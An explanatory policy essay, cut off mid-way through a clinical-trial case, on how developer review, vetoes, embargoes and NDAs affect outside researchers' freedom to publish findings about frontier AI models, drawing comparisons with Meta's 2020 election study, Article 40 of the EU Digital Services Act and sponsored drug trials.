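# Publication rights and developer review when outside researchers are given access to frontier AI models

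## Why outside access is required and what conditions come with it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Many of these models are closed, which means that the developer, the company that builds the model, keeps its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves) on machines it controls. Everyone else can send the model inputs and read its outputs through an app or a programming interface, but they cannot copy the model, look inside it or see what the developer found when testing it.

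Governments, customers and the public depend on the developer for much of what they know about a model's dangers. Proposals to open closed models aim to address that dependence by giving outside assessors access to the developer's model or information. These assessors may be researchers, evaluators or auditors, but they do not work for the developer. Their access usually comes with conditions on what they may publish, and some of those conditions defeat the purpose of having an outside assessor.

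### What an assessor needs

Many serious tests require more access than an ordinary account provides. The developer's safety filters hide what the model could do without them, and usage limits can keep a tester from running enough trials to be sure of a result. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts an evaluator's needs into model access, information and time.

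Model access comes in degrees. With black-box access, the assessor sends prompts and reads outputs, sometimes from a special version of the model that does not refuse requests. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the ability to train the model further and see what changes. Assessors also want information about training data, safeguards and the developer's own test results. Time is often scarcer than access or information. For example, Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

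How much access a researcher needs depends on the question. NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, points out in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that a researcher who suspects an application of unlawful discrimination may need only its inputs and outputs. Someone who wants to know what a thief could do with stolen model weights needs far more. Some risks lie in the company rather than the model, for instance in how closely it monitors the AI agents that write its own code. To assess these risks, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* putting assessors inside the developer's offices with access like an employee's.

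### Mandated and voluntary access

Access is voluntary when the developer grants it by contract and may refuse, narrow or end it, and mandated when a law requires the developer to give it to qualified outsiders. Access today is overwhelmingly voluntary. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and assessors who depend on the developer's goodwill. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works through voluntary agreements. In 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded assessors, which is still a form of voluntary access.

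As of November 2026, no law appears to give independent researchers a right of access to the weights of a frontier model, judging from what the laws contain rather than from a court ruling. California's law relies on developers to disclose their practices and on government bodies to check them (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). New York has a similar law, and Illinois adds a yearly audit by a third party whom the developer hires. A federal bill, the Frontier Act, would require independent evaluation, but it was still a proposal in September 2026 (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). The closest thing to a right for researchers is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which from January 2027 will let vetted researchers request data from OpenAI about the risks of ChatGPT. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the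 EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes this access to data but does not mention weights.

### The argument from independence

The case against letting developers control publication has three steps.

1. A mandate burdens the developer.
2. What justifies the burden is knowledge that the developer has not filtered.
3. A condition that lets the developer decide what the public reads puts the filter back.

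Outside access burdens developers, whose staff have to vet and supervise the visitors, and each visitor could leak information. Access also creates legal exposure. For example, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that a security consultant had written about a breach of its systems.

The second step needs more defence because outsiders bring skill as well as unfiltered knowledge. British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, and that benefit does not depend on publication. But a developer can hire skilled people, and it has its own reasons to want a private report on its model's faults. Sceptics will still have reason to discount what it finds about its own model. Brundage and colleagues point out that the company judging whether a model is too risky to release is also trying to move quickly and gain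 market position. When it publishes its own results, outsiders cannot tell whether it softened or withheld the bad ones.

If that is what the mandate achieves, the third step seems to follow almost automatically, because a developer whose consent is required controls whether the outside report appears, just as it does with its own reports.

There are two serious replies to the argument against letting developers block publication. The first is that developers may grant access only if they control what is published. Charnock, Williams and colleagues discuss an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings, and they acknowledge that it could persuade more companies to take part. This reply has some force when access is voluntary, since a blocked report can still lead to repairs, but much less under a mandate, because the developer cannot refuse to take part. The second is that a veto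 over the public version does not limit what a regulator knows if the regulator reads the full text. This is correct, so the argument against a veto applies most strongly where the purpose of access is research that other people can read, check and use.

The third step is also too broad if it covers every condition, because many conditions give the developer some say without letting it decide.

### The conditions in order of force

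Developers usually impose confidentiality through a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the assessor to reveal whatever it defines as confidential. Many agreements add prepublication review, in which the developer sees the draft before the public does. This can mean anything from receiving a courtesy copy to holding a veto, depending on what the contract allows the developer to do after seeing the draft.

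| Condition | What the developer may do | What the public gets if the developer uses it to the full |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a draft | Read the report a set time before it appears | The whole report |
| Comments on accuracy | Point out errors, which the assessor may accept or reject | The whole report, perhaps with the developer's objections |
| Redaction of listed categories | Have specified information removed | A report with gaps |
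| Fixed embargo | Delay the report until a set date | The whole report, late |
| Open-ended embargo | Delay the report with no set date | Possibly nothing |
| Approval right | Stop the report by withholding consent | Nothing |

When the developer has only a right to advance notice and comment, the assessor still decides what to publish. An approval right lets the developer block any finding, as does an open-ended embargo when the developer controls the event that would end it.

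Redaction rights are harder to classify because their effect depends on what the developer may remove. A right to remove passwords, personal data and trade secrets affects a few lines, but a right to remove "non-public information" covers nearly everything an assessor learned through its access, and works much like a right to approve the findings. The effect also depends on who settles disputes over particular lines, which Brundage and colleagues would send to arbitration. With either kind of right, it helps if the assessor publishes a redaction statement on whether the missing material mattered to its conclusions, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend.

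A fixed embargo only delays publication, but the delay can matter a lot. Developers change their systems so often that an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks, and a report held for six months may describe a system that nobody runs any more.

Besides the approval right, another power is the silent exit, which lets the developer leave an assessment without the public learning that it took part. The exit clause in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* is milder because the assessment's purpose and dates become public even when the findings do not.

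### What the developer may fairly protect

Developers have good reasons for wanting some of these powers, most obviously to protect trade secrets. An assessor with grey-box access can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns, and an assessor who visits several companies can unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Much of this protection can come from controlling access rather than reviewing publications. In patent cases, for example, the other side's experts read source code on a secured computer and take no copies away.

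Security is a separate interest and a sound reason for a fixed embargo, because intruders can use a precise account of a gap in the developer's monitoring until someone closes it. Personal data belongs to third parties who never agreed to any assessment. For example, NTIA describes a test for biased lending advice that requires loan applicants' records. Removing names rarely changes a report's conclusion.

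Outsiders who have spent a week with an unfamiliar system will make some factual errors, which hurt everyone involved, so the developer should have a chance to comment. Brundage and colleagues also propose documenting the developer's responses and, where appropriate, including them in the final record, so that readers can see what the developer disputed and how the assessor answered.

Hazardous results are the most difficult because their details could help someone cause serious harm, for example in biology or computer security. In biology, even the test questions and answer keys may be too dangerous to publish. Some redactions may have to be permanent, and in rare cases the conclusion alone might be dangerous, so someone must be able to withhold the whole report. This need not be the developer, which also has a commercial interest in keeping results unpublished.

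Embarrassment is not on the list, although developers reasonably worry about it. An assessment that could never embarrass anyone would give no assurance, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues say that developers will largely have to bear the risk of embarrassment.

### What selective publication does to the record

If a developer can veto publication, the public can be misled even when every published report is accurate. Suppose outside assessors complete 100 assessments, of which 30 are unfavourable, and the developer blocks half of those 30. The public sees 85 reports, of which 15, or about 18%, are unfavourable, while the true share is 30%. In general, if *u* is the true unfavourable share and *b* is the fraction of unfavourable reports that the developer blocks, the unfavourable share of published reports is *u*(1 − *b*) / (1 − *ub*).

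Readers cannot work out the true share of unfavourable reports from the published ones alone. If the developer had blocked nothing, the 85 published reports would reflect the true share, 18%. But the same 85 would appear if assessors had written 145 reports, 75 of them unfavourable, and the developer had blocked four in five of the unfavourable ones. The true share would then be 52%. Favourable reports also become less credible, because readers don't know how many unfavourable ones the developer blocked.

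A public register would change this by listing every assessment on the day it begins. In this example, readers would see 100 entries and 85 reports, so they would know that 15 are missing. The true share of unfavourable reports would be 15% if all the missing ones were favourable and 30% if all were unfavourable. A reader who assumed the worst would be right in this case. If readers assume that every missing report is unfavourable, the developer gains little by blocking one.

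Reports also go missing for ordinary reasons. If one in five of the 85 unblocked reports is merely late, because the assessor is rerunning a test or the developer is still checking facts, then 17 reports are late, three of them unfavourable. Readers find 68 reports, 12 of them unfavourable, and 32 gaps. The true unfavourable share could now be anywhere from 12% to 44%, and the developer can describe any blocked report as delayed. A deadline for each entry would remove most of this ambiguity, because a report still missing after its deadline needs an explanation, but an open-ended embargo sets no deadline.

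Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker, similar to a register, that would show each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. To expose missing reports, it would also have to list audits when they begin.

### Control before the draft exists

A register is also incomplete, because it counts only the assessments that someone began. A developer can shape the record well before there is a draft to review, through the scope and dates of the work and the prospect of inviting the researchers back.

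An assessor may be independent in choosing the question, in analysis or in publication without being independent in the other two. For example, an assessor with a guaranteed right to publish, but whose contract covers only how a chatbot answers the public, would have nothing to report about the unreleased model that the developer's own staff use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their scope as problems emerge. They also want auditors to define their own measures and criteria for success, because an assessor that must apply the developer's preferred test has lost independence in analysis even if it chose the topic.

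A developer that decides when outsiders review it can choose a moment that suits it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that companies may commission one-off reviews more readily when they expect a favourable result. A fixed schedule removes that choice, but it also gives the developer time to prepare.

The prospect of renewed access is the least visible way for a developer to influence findings, because no contract clause has to mention it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models already risk losing access or facing legal threats. An assessor who hopes to return next year therefore has a reason to phrase this year's findings gently. Paying the same fee whatever the result does not remove this incentive, because the developer still decides whether to offer another contract. A legal mandate for assessments may not remove it either, because if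 the developer can pick the assessor, it can still decline to invite a critic back.

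## Platform data: Meta's 2020 election study and Article 40 of the EU Digital Services Act

Social media companies faced demands for outside access several years before AI developers did. They hold records of what hundreds of millions of people read and share, and researchers studying how this affects politics can't get most of those records anywhere else. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, voluntarily gave a group of academics access and promised not to veto their papers. Two years later the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which lets a public authority order a large platform to give researchers its data. Neither arrangement gives the company the right to approve findings, but they differ in who can refuse researchers' requests before there are any findings.

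### How Meta and the academics divided control

Meta's study looked at how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US presidential election. Meta, then called Facebook, published the main terms when it announced the project in August 2020 (Facebook, 2020). Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 more researchers. Meta paid for the research, including recruitment and data collection, but did not pay the academics.

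The experiments changed what consenting users saw. Some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the ranking algorithm's order, some saw no reshared posts, and others saw fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports another experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, 27% of whom received money to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. Staying off made almost no difference to how polarized people were but reduced their political participation, mostly online. Outside researchers could not have run experiments like these without Meta's cooperation.

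The two teams worked together at every stage, but the terms of the collaboration determined which team made the final decisions. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) gives the academics' own account, and *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes who handled the data.

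| Stage | What the academics controlled | What Meta controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and designs | They proposed and selected them | It could reject a design on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds |
| Analysis plan | Lead academic authors had the final say and registered the plan in advance | Its researchers helped to write the plan |
| Data | They reviewed and approved the code that processed the raw records | It held the raw records and wrote that code |
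| Draft | Lead academic authors had the final say over the text | Its researchers commented |
| Publication | They decided to publish | It could review the paper and remove confidential or personal information |

Facebook's announcement described the last of these powers as a right to "review (not approve or reject)" research before publication, and said the company had no veto. Meta had a redaction right over two categories of information, personal and confidential. Personal information is a narrow category, but "confidential" could be wide or narrow depending on the contract, which the company said anyone could read on the website of Social Science One, a body that arranges academic access to Facebook data.

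The academics later described the right as only a right to request changes that would protect confidential or personal information. The difference in wording matters because a company that can remove a passage has more power than one that can only ask. Meta seems to have used the right sparingly. It reviewed one of the project's papers, on how leaving Facebook or Instagram affected people's emotional state, and asked for no changes.

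Registering the plans also limited what either side could hide. Before the data existed, the researchers wrote down the outcomes they would measure and the analyses they would run. They kept those plans private during the study and released each one with its paper, so readers can check whether the paper reports everything the researchers planned. This works less well when a paper never appears, because its plan stays private too. A register that is public from the first day would let readers see those plans as well.

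### What the observer concluded

The project also had an observer, which research agreements with companies rarely provide for. Meta and the academics gave Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, access to their meetings, emails and drafts so that he could report on how the collaboration worked. He was neither on Meta's payroll nor an author of the papers. Over three years he attended about 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. *Science* published his assessment, "Independence by Permission", in July 2023, and Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about it in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

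Wagner called the studies rigorous, carefully checked and trustworthy, and he agreed that the academics controlled the interpretation of their results. But he concluded that nobody should use the project as a model. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) quotes the end of his commentary: "independence by permission is not independent at all."

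All of his evidence concerns decisions made before the papers were drafted. None of it concerns a blocked or altered paper, although his criticism sounds like an accusation of censorship.

Meta limited which experiments the academics could run. Some wanted to create new features and test whether they reduced polarization. Meta allowed experiments that removed something or switched to a simpler version, such as a chronological feed, but not ones that required new engineering. The project could therefore measure the effects of taking a feature away, but not whether a better-designed Facebook would have had different effects.

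The outside academics also could not see the raw data on individual users. Academics who work with social media companies often get this access by becoming temporary employees, but this group refused because it wanted no financial ties to Meta. Its members therefore depended more on Meta's staff, reviewing code and watching over shared screens as Meta's researchers ran analyses.

Even as an observer, Wagner found the dependence hard to measure. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but would probably not volunteer anything. He then saw an example that fit this description. One team wanted data on who follows whom, and Meta refused to provide it at the level of individual users. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics said that it would have been nice to have network data. A Meta researcher replied that they could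 have had some, since another team was using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's staff had been holding back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. On questions of method, however, he saw Meta's researchers eagerly offer suggestions.

The order of publication is a second ambiguous case. The project planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first. They had told Wagner that those papers were probably the least likely to find large effects. When the first four papers came out, many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for the state of American politics. But the experiments were quicker to analyse than the other studies and easier to place in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order. Wagner does not claim to know which reason mattered more. He claims that Meta guided the choice, which seems right whatever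 the motive.

A year later, according to Jackson (2024) in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, five social scientists wrote to *Science* to object that the project's paper on Facebook's ranking algorithm had not accounted for a temporary change to the algorithm. Meta had made the change after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. A company that hosts a study can change the product being studied while the study runs. Requiring the company to give researchers a log of product changes would help with this problem, which a rule about drafts does not address.

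### Meta's and the academics' defence

Meta and the academics both defended the project's independence on the day the first papers appeared. Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, claimed in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout." The Center for Social Media and Politics, which Tucker co-directs, stressed that Meta could reject study designs only on the agreed grounds and could not censor findings.

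These statements were published alongside Wagner's commentary and are not replies to it. They are mostly about the absence of a veto, which he never disputed. Clegg's phrase is an overstatement, because researchers who are not allowed to see the raw data or design new features do not have full operational independence.

A better defence is that the only alternative was to have no study. Wagner himself accepts that the academics could not have written many of these papers without the collaboration. Tucker told Times Higher Education that the results showed how valuable it is for platforms to give outsiders data. If a company is free to refuse, researchers may reasonably accept its conditions to get evidence they could not get otherwise, as long as they publish those conditions. Like the case for exit clauses, this argument is weak once a law requires access.

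The papers' release also showed that a company can influence how the public receives a report it cannot change. The project's rules were supposed to keep results from Meta's executives until a few weeks before publication, but Meta still wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers were public. It waited after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly. In the statement, Clegg said there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had claimed they did, and *Science* also objected to Clegg's reading of the results. The academics' own announcement led instead with the finding that algorithms are extremely influential in what people see.

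Even advance notice gives the company time to prepare its own account of the findings. The academics sensibly hired their own press team, refused to meet Meta's, and insisted that the company say nothing until the papers were out. An agreement that gives a developer an early look at a report could include a sentence barring the developer from commenting before publication.

### Who may demand data under Article 40

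Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets a national regulator, rather than the company, decide whether researchers get access to platform data. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The regulator is the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the platform has its European base, which is Ireland for Meta, TikTok and X.

A researcher who wants unpublished data applies to become a "vetted researcher" for one particular project. Prighter's *Data access and scrutiny* reproduces the article, which sets out these conditions:

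- The researcher belongs to a university or another organisation whose main purpose is research.
- The researcher is independent of commercial interests and discloses who funds the work.
- The researcher can keep the data secure and confidential and can protect personal information.
- The project needs the data it asks for, and the request is proportionate to its aims.
- The research concerns systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or the platform's measures against them.
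- The researcher commits to publishing the results free of charge within a reasonable time after finishing.

The Coordinator checks these conditions and, if the project meets them, sends the platform a formal demand called a reasoned request. The platform does not choose the researcher and has no say in whether the question is worth asking, which removes two of the ways Meta shaped the 2020 study.

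The commitment to publish is limited by EU data protection law and is "subject to the rights and interests of the recipients of the service concerned", who are the platform's users. Another paragraph of the same article, on how officials must handle data they obtain for their own supervision, also protects the interests of platforms and mentions trade secrets by name. The publication clause mentions neither platforms' interests nor trade secrets. Legislators probably left them out on purpose, since they included them in the other paragraph. The natural reading is therefore that a researcher may have to withhold results to protect users' privacy but not the company's interests.

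This reading is limited because a vetted researcher must also meet the confidentiality requirements attached to the particular request, which may cover trade secrets. If the Coordinator grants access to the details of a recommendation system on condition that they stay confidential, the researcher can't publish them. The researcher can still publish findings about how the system affects users, unless the Coordinator words the condition broadly enough to cover those too.

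The law is weaker on timing. It calls for publication within "a reasonable period" but sets no fixed deadline, and Article 40 does not specify what happens if a researcher finishes and publishes nothing. The Coordinator can end the access of a researcher who no longer meets the conditions, but this would do little to pressure someone who has already finished with the data.

### How a platform can object

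A platform that receives a reasoned request has 15 days to ask the Coordinator to change it. It can do so only if it does not have access to the data, or if handing the data over would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, "in particular trade secrets." The platform must propose another way of giving access, or other data that would serve the same purpose, rather than simply refuse. The Coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

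The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), adopted that July, sets out the procedure. It is a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that supplies technical detail. It requires the Coordinator to consider whether the platform has substantiated the alleged vulnerability, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how far the planned security measures already reduce it. The preamble treats commercial considerations as a reason to change how the platform provides the data, for instance with tighter security, and not as an automatic ground for refusing access.

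A platform that loses may ask for mediation. The Coordinator can decline to take part, and the platform pays all the costs. If mediation fails, the Coordinator's decision stands. Either side may still go to court at any point.

| Step | Time limit | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Turning an application into a reasoned request | 80 working days, longer if the Coordinator gives reasons | Coordinator |
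| Platform's objection | 15 days | Platform decides whether to object |
| Ruling on the objection | 15 days | Coordinator |
| Platform's request for mediation | 5 working days | Coordinator may decline |
| Choosing a mediator and starting | 20 working days from that request | Both sides must agree |
| Mediation | 40 working days | Coordinator's ruling stands if there is no agreement |

If every step takes its full time and nobody extends a deadline, a researcher waits about 33 weeks, or nearly eight months, for data under Article 40. A lawsuit could make the wait much longer.

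But while the platform can guess that a topic is risky for it and make every project on that topic slow and expensive, it has to object before anyone knows what the research will find. This largely prevents it from blocking only the unflattering results, which would distort the published record. The objection also goes to an official who has to judge the platform's reasons, whereas a draft sent to a company goes to someone with an interest in the findings.

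### Confidentiality agreements and drafts in the 2025 rules

The delegated act gives the Coordinator control over access modalities, which are the technical, legal and organisational conditions under which researchers get the data. Platforms must publish suggested modalities for each kind of data, but these do not bind the Coordinator.

For sensitive data, the Coordinator may require a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where researchers can analyse records without taking them away. The operator, which can be the platform or a third party, must prevent unauthorised copying, give each researcher their own login, keep logs, and provide enough computing power for the project.

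The choice of operator can affect whether the platform sees a researcher's findings before publication. Someone has to check that the tables and charts a researcher exports contain no personal data. If the platform's staff do this, they will see the results before there is a draft, and a dispute about whether a table is safe to export can have much the same effect as a dispute about whether the researcher may publish it. The platform could also learn from the logs which analyses the researcher ran. The act does not require the person who checks exports to be independent of the platform. A Coordinator who wanted to keep the findings from the platform would do well to insist on a third-party operator whenever the data allows it.

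When setting the access modalities, the Coordinator must take into account "any proposed contractual clauses, such as non-disclosure agreements", between the lead researcher and the platform. An NDA is therefore permitted but not required, and the Coordinator decides whether to make it a condition of access. The act does not limit what an NDA may cover or require it to leave researchers free to publish their findings, so the Coordinator could in principle accept an unusually broad one.

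The act doesn't say whether a platform may review a paper before publication. The closest wording is in the same list of things for the Coordinator to consider, which includes organisational measures "such as internal review processes, restrictions of access rights and information sharing." Because the surrounding items are about keeping data safe, "internal review processes" more naturally means review inside the organisation that handles the data. A platform's lawyers might argue that the phrase also covers the platform's own review of drafts, but that would be a strained reading.

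Two prohibitions come close to preventing a platform from imposing draft review on its own, through a contract that it asks researchers to sign before they log in. Platforms may not add data management requirements, such as rules on storage and deletion, or limit standard analytical tools, if this may hinder the research and the reasoned request does not mention it. They also may not attach conditions to the processing of personal data beyond those in the request. Draft review is not obviously "data management", but a review whose stated purpose is to check for personal data might well fall under the second prohibition. The stronger argument is that the law gives the Coordinator the job of setting the legal conditions of access, and a platform that adds another condition takes over part of that job. No court has ruled on this argument, and the act does not settle the question explicitly.

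The transparency rules add a further safeguard. When the Coordinator issues a reasoned request, it must publish an overview with the research topic, the platform, a description of the data and the access modalities. If the Coordinator included an NDA or draft review in the modalities, the public should be able to see that it exists. The overviews also register projects from the start, so outsiders can notice when a study leads to no paper. This register is imperfect because the overviews need not name the researchers and there is no publication date to check against.

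### The platforms' own terms

Article 40 has a second route, for data that anyone can already see on the platform, such as public posts. The platform must give access to a wider group that includes non-profit organisations. No Coordinator vets the applicants, the law does not require them to commit to publishing, and the delegated act's rules for vetted researchers do not apply. Companies usually provide the data through research interfaces and write the terms themselves. This is the route where they are most likely to still require researchers to send them papers before publication.

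TikTok's terms are the best-known example. Dark Reading's *TikTok API Rules Stymie User Data Analysis*, citing Bloomberg, described the August 2023 version as giving the company "publication review over any findings." UCSB DREAM Lab's *The TikTok API*, a guide for researchers at the University of California, describes a milder duty to send TikTok a courtesy copy at least 30 days before publication. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the terms, or reporters may have described a duty to give notice as a right of review. A duty to send a courtesy copy does not by itself allow TikTok to block publication.

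It isn't quite harmless, though. According to the same guide, researchers may not publish work that violates TikTok's terms, and there are many ways to violate them. Tech Policy Press' *TikTok’s API Guidelines Are a Minefield for Researchers* argues that there was no plausible way to get a paper published without breaking some rule. A company that receives a critical paper a month early can therefore threaten to enforce its terms against a researcher who has almost certainly broken them. In The Star's *TikTok’s rules deter researchers from crunching data on users, misinformation* (2023), a researcher in New York criticised the terms but would not be named, for fear that TikTok would cut off access.

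The Star also reports that some social media companies asked to review research on privacy grounds, then used the review to try to keep unfavourable information from the public. The report names no company or paper, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Still, it shows why Article 40's separation of the two jobs is valuable. Privacy is a good reason to check a paper, but the company doesn't have to be the one checking it.

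The Center for Social Media and Politics' *The Problem with TikTok’s New Researcher API Is Not TikTok* points out that YouTube, like TikTok, requires researchers to provide a copy of their papers before publication. Tech Policy Press' *Comparing Platform Research API Requirements* also finds this requirement at both companies, although YouTube asks for reasonable efforts. Before it became X, Twitter had an academic interface that many researchers praised for its openness, but its terms also required them to refresh their data regularly and delete posts that users had since removed. Meta's main tool, the Meta Content Library, opened in 2023 and lets approved researchers search public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

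Rules on refreshing data may do more damage to research than a requirement to send the platform a courtesy copy of the paper. TikTok made researchers update their data every 15 days and delete whatever was no longer available. Two teams who run the same analysis a month apart will then have different data, and neither can check the other's result. A researcher accused of an error may have had to delete the evidence that would answer the accusation. *Harnessing Big Data Hindered by Bias* (Bai and Gu, 2026) concludes that restrictions in platforms' terms often limit the validity of research and make it harder to replicate. In direct response to terms like TikTok's, the delegated act now bars platforms from imposing refresh and deletion rules on vetted researchers that may hinder their research, unless the Coordinator has included those rules in the request.

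Researchers using the public-data route depend on the law's general duty of access and on the Commission's willingness to enforce it. TikTok's *Research Tools* shows how a company can add its own conditions to those in the law. Its requirements that applicants be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and make proportionate requests closely follow the statute, but applicants must also accept TikTok's terms of service.

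The Commission began to enforce the duty in 2025. In October it announced a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Digital Services Act, including obstructing researchers. X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example with automated tools, and its application process created unnecessary barriers. These cases concern access to data and do not settle whether a platform may demand to see a paper before publication.

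The route for vetted researchers opened at the end of October 2025, when the delegated act came into force. The Coordinators have 80 working days to decide on each application, so decisions on the first applications were due around late February 2026.

The United States has no comparable law. The proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would let researchers submit projects to the National Science Foundation and require companies to provide data for those it approved, with privacy protections. A public body would choose the projects, as in Europe. If lawmakers want drafts checked for personal data, that requirement would fit naturally among the bill's privacy protections, and they would need to decide whether the government or the company does the checking.

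### Where platform data and AI models differ

Platform data is sensitive mainly because it describes people, and researchers can usually separate the people from the findings. The 2020 study found that reshared posts exposed Facebook users to more content from untrustworthy sources. Nobody needs to see an individual's feed to understand or use that result. Researchers can keep names and data on small groups inside a secure environment and release the averages. Article 40 can therefore address nearly all of the danger before access begins, with little need for a review of drafts.

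A test of an AI model may create dangerous information that did not exist before. Suppose an assessor asks a version of a model without safety filters to help with a laboratory procedure for growing a pathogen, to find out whether it can. If it can, its answer is hazardous. Removing names doesn't reduce that hazard, and although leaving out the procedure does, readers then have to take more of the conclusion on trust.

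The timing of Article 40's objection, which comes before access, also suits models less well. A Coordinator can weigh the likelihood and severity of harm because the request describes data the platform already holds, but nobody can list what a model will produce before it is tested. A mandate for model access would therefore need a second check once the results are in, at least for work on biology, chemistry and computer security. The platform rules include no such check, but it could follow their principle that the company may object and someone else decides. The delegated act already lets Coordinators consult experts with no ties to the company or the researchers. Experts reviewing hazardous results would need different training and probably security clearances.

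Another difference is that a platform can copy a dataset into an environment run by a university or public agency, while the weights of a closed model stay on the developer's machines. Assessors will therefore often work on site with the developer's staff beside them, a position close to that of the academics in Meta's study. Wagner's observations about staff who answer only the exact question asked, and about who sets priorities, apply more directly to such visits than anything in Article 40 does.

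Access to AI models would also have to be faster. An eight-month procedure is an annoyance for a social scientist, since Facebook in 2020 was still worth studying in 2023, but it would make testing impossible for an assessor who has a week to examine a model before its release. A law on model access would have to provide for assessors to be approved in advance, so that only the details of a particular test remain to be settled when a new model arrives.

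The platform data that vetted researchers may request includes advertising prices, the results of companies' internal experiments and records of how moderation systems work. A detailed paper on what those systems miss could help people evade them. Many questions about AI models, though, have answers that are safe to publish, such as whether a chatbot gives worse advice to some groups of users or flatters people who are unwell. The platform rules suit that research well, and a developer that wants to read every draft because a few might be hazardous is asking for much more than the hazard justifies. Much of the ChatGPT data that vetted researchers will want consists of conversation records, which are sensitive for the same reason as a Facebook feed and can be protected in the same secure environments.

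## Sponsored clinical trials: what company review did to publication

Many drug companies have the right to approve research they pay for, whereas Meta promised not to veto the 2020 election papers and Article 40 gives platforms no right to approve research. A clinical trial tests a treatment on patients, and the company that makes the treatment often pays for the trial. This company, called the sponsor, signs an agreement with the investigators, the doctors and researchers who run the trial.

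Ethics committees keep a copy of each trial's plan, or protocol, which often includes the terms on publication. Researchers have used these archives to count how many sponsors had the right to block a paper, but it is much harder to find out how many did.

### The usual clauses

Ownership of the data can matter as much as any rule about manuscripts. An investigator who does not own the results may need the sponsor's permission to use them, even if the agreement gives the sponsor no veto over publication. In a multi-hospital trial, investigators may also see only their own patients' records. Duke Health reported that, in a survey of US medical schools by Duke researchers, a median of 1% of agreements required that authors reporting on a multi-hospital trial have independent access to all the data.

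Review clauses give the sponsor a number of days to read a manuscript before the investigators submit it. *Feasibility of evaluating abemaciclib neuropharmacokinetics of diffuse midline glioma using intratumoral microdialysis*, the protocol of a brain tumour trial, gives outside collaborators 30 days to make advisory comments. They may then ask for up to 30 more days to protect confidential data and intellectual property. Patents are a common reason for such an extension, because publishing an invention before applying for a patent can forfeit the right to one.

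Some agreements also stop individual hospitals from publishing their own patients' results before the main paper appears. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) accepts this restriction because partial results can confuse readers, but calls for it to end once the main results are out.

A consent clause is much stronger. It forbids publication without the sponsor's permission, and it doesn't have to set a deadline for the sponsor's answer.

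### Betty Dong's levothyroxine study

Levothyroxine replaces a hormone that an underactive thyroid fails to make. One brand, Synthroid, dominated a US market worth $600 million a year, partly because its manufacturer, Flint Laboratories, claimed that other versions were not equivalent. In 1987 Flint asked Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to test that claim. She had recently published a comparison that favoured two brand-name products, including Synthroid, and she and Flint both expected the new study to favour Synthroid again.

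*Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997) describes what happened next. Rennie was a party to the dispute as a deputy editor of *JAMA*, the medical journal that was going to publish Dong's paper, but he relies heavily on letters and memos from the time.

The contract that Dong signed in May 1988 made her data confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent from Flint Laboratories." Dong assumed that the clause was routine. University policy prohibited such clauses and allowed a sponsor at most 30 days to comment, plus 60 if it wanted to file a patent. But the university did not generally require central review of such contracts until 1993, and nobody caught the clause.

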